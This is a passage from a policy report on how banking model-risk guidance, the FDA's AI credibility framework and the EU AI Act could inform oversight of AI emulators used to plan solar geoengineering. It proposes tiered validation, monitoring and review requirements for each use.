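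Banks can compare a model's predicted loan losses with actual losses every quarter. For aerosol injection, no such comparison is possible until the programme has started, so ministers have to decide without the most direct evidence banks use to check their models.

### How the US drug regulator judges AI evidence

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a closer match because it deals with decisions made before all the outcomes are known. It covers AI that produces evidence about whether a drug is safe, effective or well made. DiMe, a digital-medicine society, summarises its seven steps. A company defines the question, specifies how it will use the model to answer it, and assesses the risk. It then writes a plan for establishing that the model is credible for that use, carries out the plan, documents the results and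 decides whether the model is adequate.

Risk in this framework combines the model's influence, meaning how much of the evidence comes from it, with the consequence of a wrong decision. In one of the draft's examples, a company wants to use AI to choose which patients can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect, instead of staying under observation. The model alone would decide, and a mistake could kill someone, so influence and consequence are both high.

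A company whose model is not credible enough for a particular use can reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence, do more testing, add safeguards, change the model, or give up that use. A government considering injection has much the same choices. It can't make the consequences of a bad plan small, but it can reduce the emulator's influence by running the plan in several Earth system models and consulting observations.

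Davies (2026), in *The FDA*, still described the FDA text as a draft in February, 13 months after its release. RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* reports that the agency's drug centre has 85 guidance documents on its agenda, many carried over from the previous agenda. Even final guidance of this kind would not normally be binding. Companies have reason to follow it because they cannot sell a new drug in the United States without the agency's approval, and nobody has comparable power over aerosol injection.

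### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it would probably not apply to most emulators. The law, as adopted in 2024, exempts AI built and used solely for scientific research, which would cover a neural emulator in a university. If a ministry used the same emulator to advise on deploying solar geoengineering, the exemption would probably end because research would no longer be its only purpose.

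Even then, the strictest duties might not apply. They fall mainly on AI in products that already need safety checks and on a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit, policing and the safety of water and electricity supplies. Advice on climate policy is not on the list. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a government might claim that exemption for an injection programme.

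Some emulators may not count as AI under the Act. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines exclude machine learning that only speeds up established physics-based simulations, for example by approximating cloud processes in weather forecasting. It is less clear whether an emulator that replaces a whole Earth system model is excluded. CIDER probably is, because people chose its equations in advance.

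The Act does impose duties on the makers of general-purpose AI models such as the one behind ChatGPT. A European adviser's chatbot would therefore come from a regulated supplier, but the climate map it summarised might not. The American banking guidance has the opposite gap.

### The parts worth borrowing

Five parts of these systems would carry over to emulators. The least demanding is a written statement of purpose, in which a developer or user records what question the emulator is used to answer, for which region and period, and what decision depends on it. CIDER's developers have done some of this by advising against using it for detailed impact studies.

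In independent validation, someone other than the developer tests the model. It works best when the reviewers use different evidence. Three independent reviewers who each have a 50% chance of spotting an error will all miss it 12.5% of the time. But if all three rely on simulations from the same climate model, and the error comes from that model, they may all miss it.

Change control means that nobody alters the model without recording the change and deciding whether to retest the model. Suppose a programme is injecting 12 million tonnes a year, each million tonnes cools the planet by about 0.1 °C, and an update to the emulator wrongly raises its estimate of cooling per tonne by 10%. Software that aims for the same temperature would then inject about 10.9 million tonnes, and the planet would be heading for about 0.1 °C of extra warming until measurements corrected the error. The bank guidance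 ties revalidation partly to the frequency and scope of changes. Craven (2025), in *AI in drug development*, notes that the FDA draft also covers the product's whole life, during which a company may alter its model many times.

Monitors would compare each of the model's predictions with what happened, starting with the haze. They should set a threshold in advance, such as a 20% error in aerosol optical depth, at which operators must investigate. Without one, operators could explain away each error as natural variability.

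The last part is a named owner, a person or office that accepts the model for a particular use and must later explain that decision. Space4Climate's *The Vital Next Step for Decision-Grade Geo-AI* (2026), a briefing on AI and satellite data, says that institutions now ask of such data, "Can we stand behind it?" An owner can answer that question only if the processing steps are traceable, so documentation matters as much as accuracy. Naming an owner would also close the gap in the table of defences, because the owner could not shift responsibility to the previous step.

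### What the Alliance for Just Deliberation asks for

These systems are all designed for cases where a company or an agency is in charge. They do not cover how outsiders should influence which scenarios researchers model. The Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering (DSG) has worked on this with CarbonPlan. Zarakas and colleagues put their downscaled injection data through several rounds of external review during the project, and DSG's 2026 white paper on downscaled scenarios describes those reviews and how they shaped the work. The team wants other groups to use the dataset as a benchmark for their own downscaling.

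In *Engineering our Planet*, a set of DSG slides, Thompson (2026) argues that communities need a legitimate say in what researchers study, how they study it, who controls the work and which deployment scenarios are considered. DSG proposes a public portal where research teams would disclose their methods, funding, conflicts of interest and data-sharing plans. The portal would keep old versions so that anyone could see what had changed. DSG also proposes independent reviews of scientific merit, especially where no agency already provides them.

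Peterson and Nicholson (2025), in *SRM Governance Horizons*, would judge whether institutions and communities are ready by whether they have access to information, authority to decide and representation. The Simulator improves access to information for anyone with an internet connection, but it doesn't affect authority or representation.

### What each use would need

Nobody has published a standard for how much checking an injection emulator needs for a particular use. The table contains a proposed one, based on the FDA's idea that scrutiny should rise with the model's influence and the consequences of error. Items in italics come from existing advice or practice, and the others are a synthesis of the evidence on testing, uncertainty and oversight.

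| Use | Tests | Uncertainty statement | Physics-based confirmation | Independent review | Accountable body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Comparison with simulations left out of the fitting | *A notice that results are not predictions* | None | None beyond a published description | The tool's publisher |
| Scenario screening | *Plans that differ in kind from the training runs* | Emulator error in the outputs used for ranking | *Full simulation of plans worth pursuing* | Journal peer review | The lead researcher |
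| Impact assessment | Separate tests for the region, season and extremes | Range across climate models *and downscaling methods* | *Earth system model output in place of CIDER* | Outside experts, some from the region | The institution that publishes it |
| Advice on deployment | At least nine unfamiliar plans in each parent model, input-removal tests and past eruptions | Range across independently built models, plus risks without known odds | Repeated runs of the exact plan in at least four models | *Experts with the standing to force changes*, some chosen by affected countries | A named minister |
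| Yearly adjustment | *Comparison of forecasts with outcomes* | Ranges for haze and temperature, published in advance | A full model, rerun as measurements arrive | *Renewed validation after significant changes* | A named operator, under a body that can order a gradual phase-out |

The notice for teaching comes from Reflective's guide to the Simulator. The requirements for screening follow Connolly's advice and Farley and colleagues' use of CIDER. For impact assessment, the comparison of downscaling methods comes from Zarakas and colleagues, and the advice against relying on CIDER comes from its developers. The remaining italic items come from the bank guidance.

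The requirements for advice on deployment are the hardest to meet. A 90% conformal range needs at least nine plans. Running nine plans three times each in four models would take 108 full simulations, and running the proposed plan three times in each model would add 12. GeoMIP's last round of simulations took about four years, so a government that began this work only after a climate emergency would be tempted to skip it.

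Screening plans with an AI model is its least controversial use with scientific value, because the plans it selects then go through a full simulation. Screening can still do harm by rejecting a good plan, which then never gets simulated. Researchers could reduce this risk by also simulating a few randomly chosen rejected plans.

A bank can usually stop using a suspect model while it investigates, but operators who adjust a large injection programme every year could not stop flying without risking termination shock. They would therefore need to keep the last validated version of the software ready, along with a simple fallback such as repeating the previous year's injection. A committee might also have to approve any change above a set size. It would need authority to act quickly, because a limit that was too tight could otherwise prevent the operators from correcting a real error.

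### Who could run the review

The UN Environment Programme convened an independent expert review of solar geoengineering as a whole, published as *One Atmosphere*. The Royal Society and the US National Academies have also published broad assessments. These bodies can recruit good scientists and have reputations to protect, but checking an emulator for a deployment decision would require staff to rerun models, inspect code and repeat these checks after every major update.

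A more practical arrangement might split the work. GeoMIP's modelling groups could run the simulations, a panel under a UN body could choose the tests and publish the results, and countries could nominate panel members. Poorer countries would need seats on the panel and money for their own analysts. The panel, whose remit no institution has today, would judge whether the emulator was good enough for the stated use and leave the decision about injection to governments.

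Independent reviewers would be hard to find because the field is small. Farley (2025), an earlier manuscript of the CIDER paper, lists authors from universities, American government laboratories and Reflective. Many of the best-qualified reviewers have therefore worked on the tools or with the people who built them. Reflective also argues that injection "may be the only option" in a world facing serious climate damage in the near future. That view does not make its Simulator wrong, but Reflective should not be the one to certify it. A review panel could include specialists from weather forecasting, statistics or banking, who know how to test models and have no stake in this one.

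Secrecy is another obstacle to review. A company might refuse to reveal its particle's properties, and a government might classify its simulations. A country that saw its models as part of the strategic rivalry Lazard describes would have little reason to let rivals inspect them. The review panel could refuse to assess anything it could not rerun, but that would matter only if other governments treated an unreviewed plan as illegitimate.

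ARIA also notes that there is no agreement on who would decide about deployment, so a review panel would not know whom to report to. ARIA's crisis simulations suggested that an independent international evidence base, trusted voices and better monitoring could be a start. Some governments might oppose even these measures. Those that want a non-use agreement could see a panel that sets conditions for using an emulator as a step towards deployment, although the panel would also give them evidence to challenge another country's plan.
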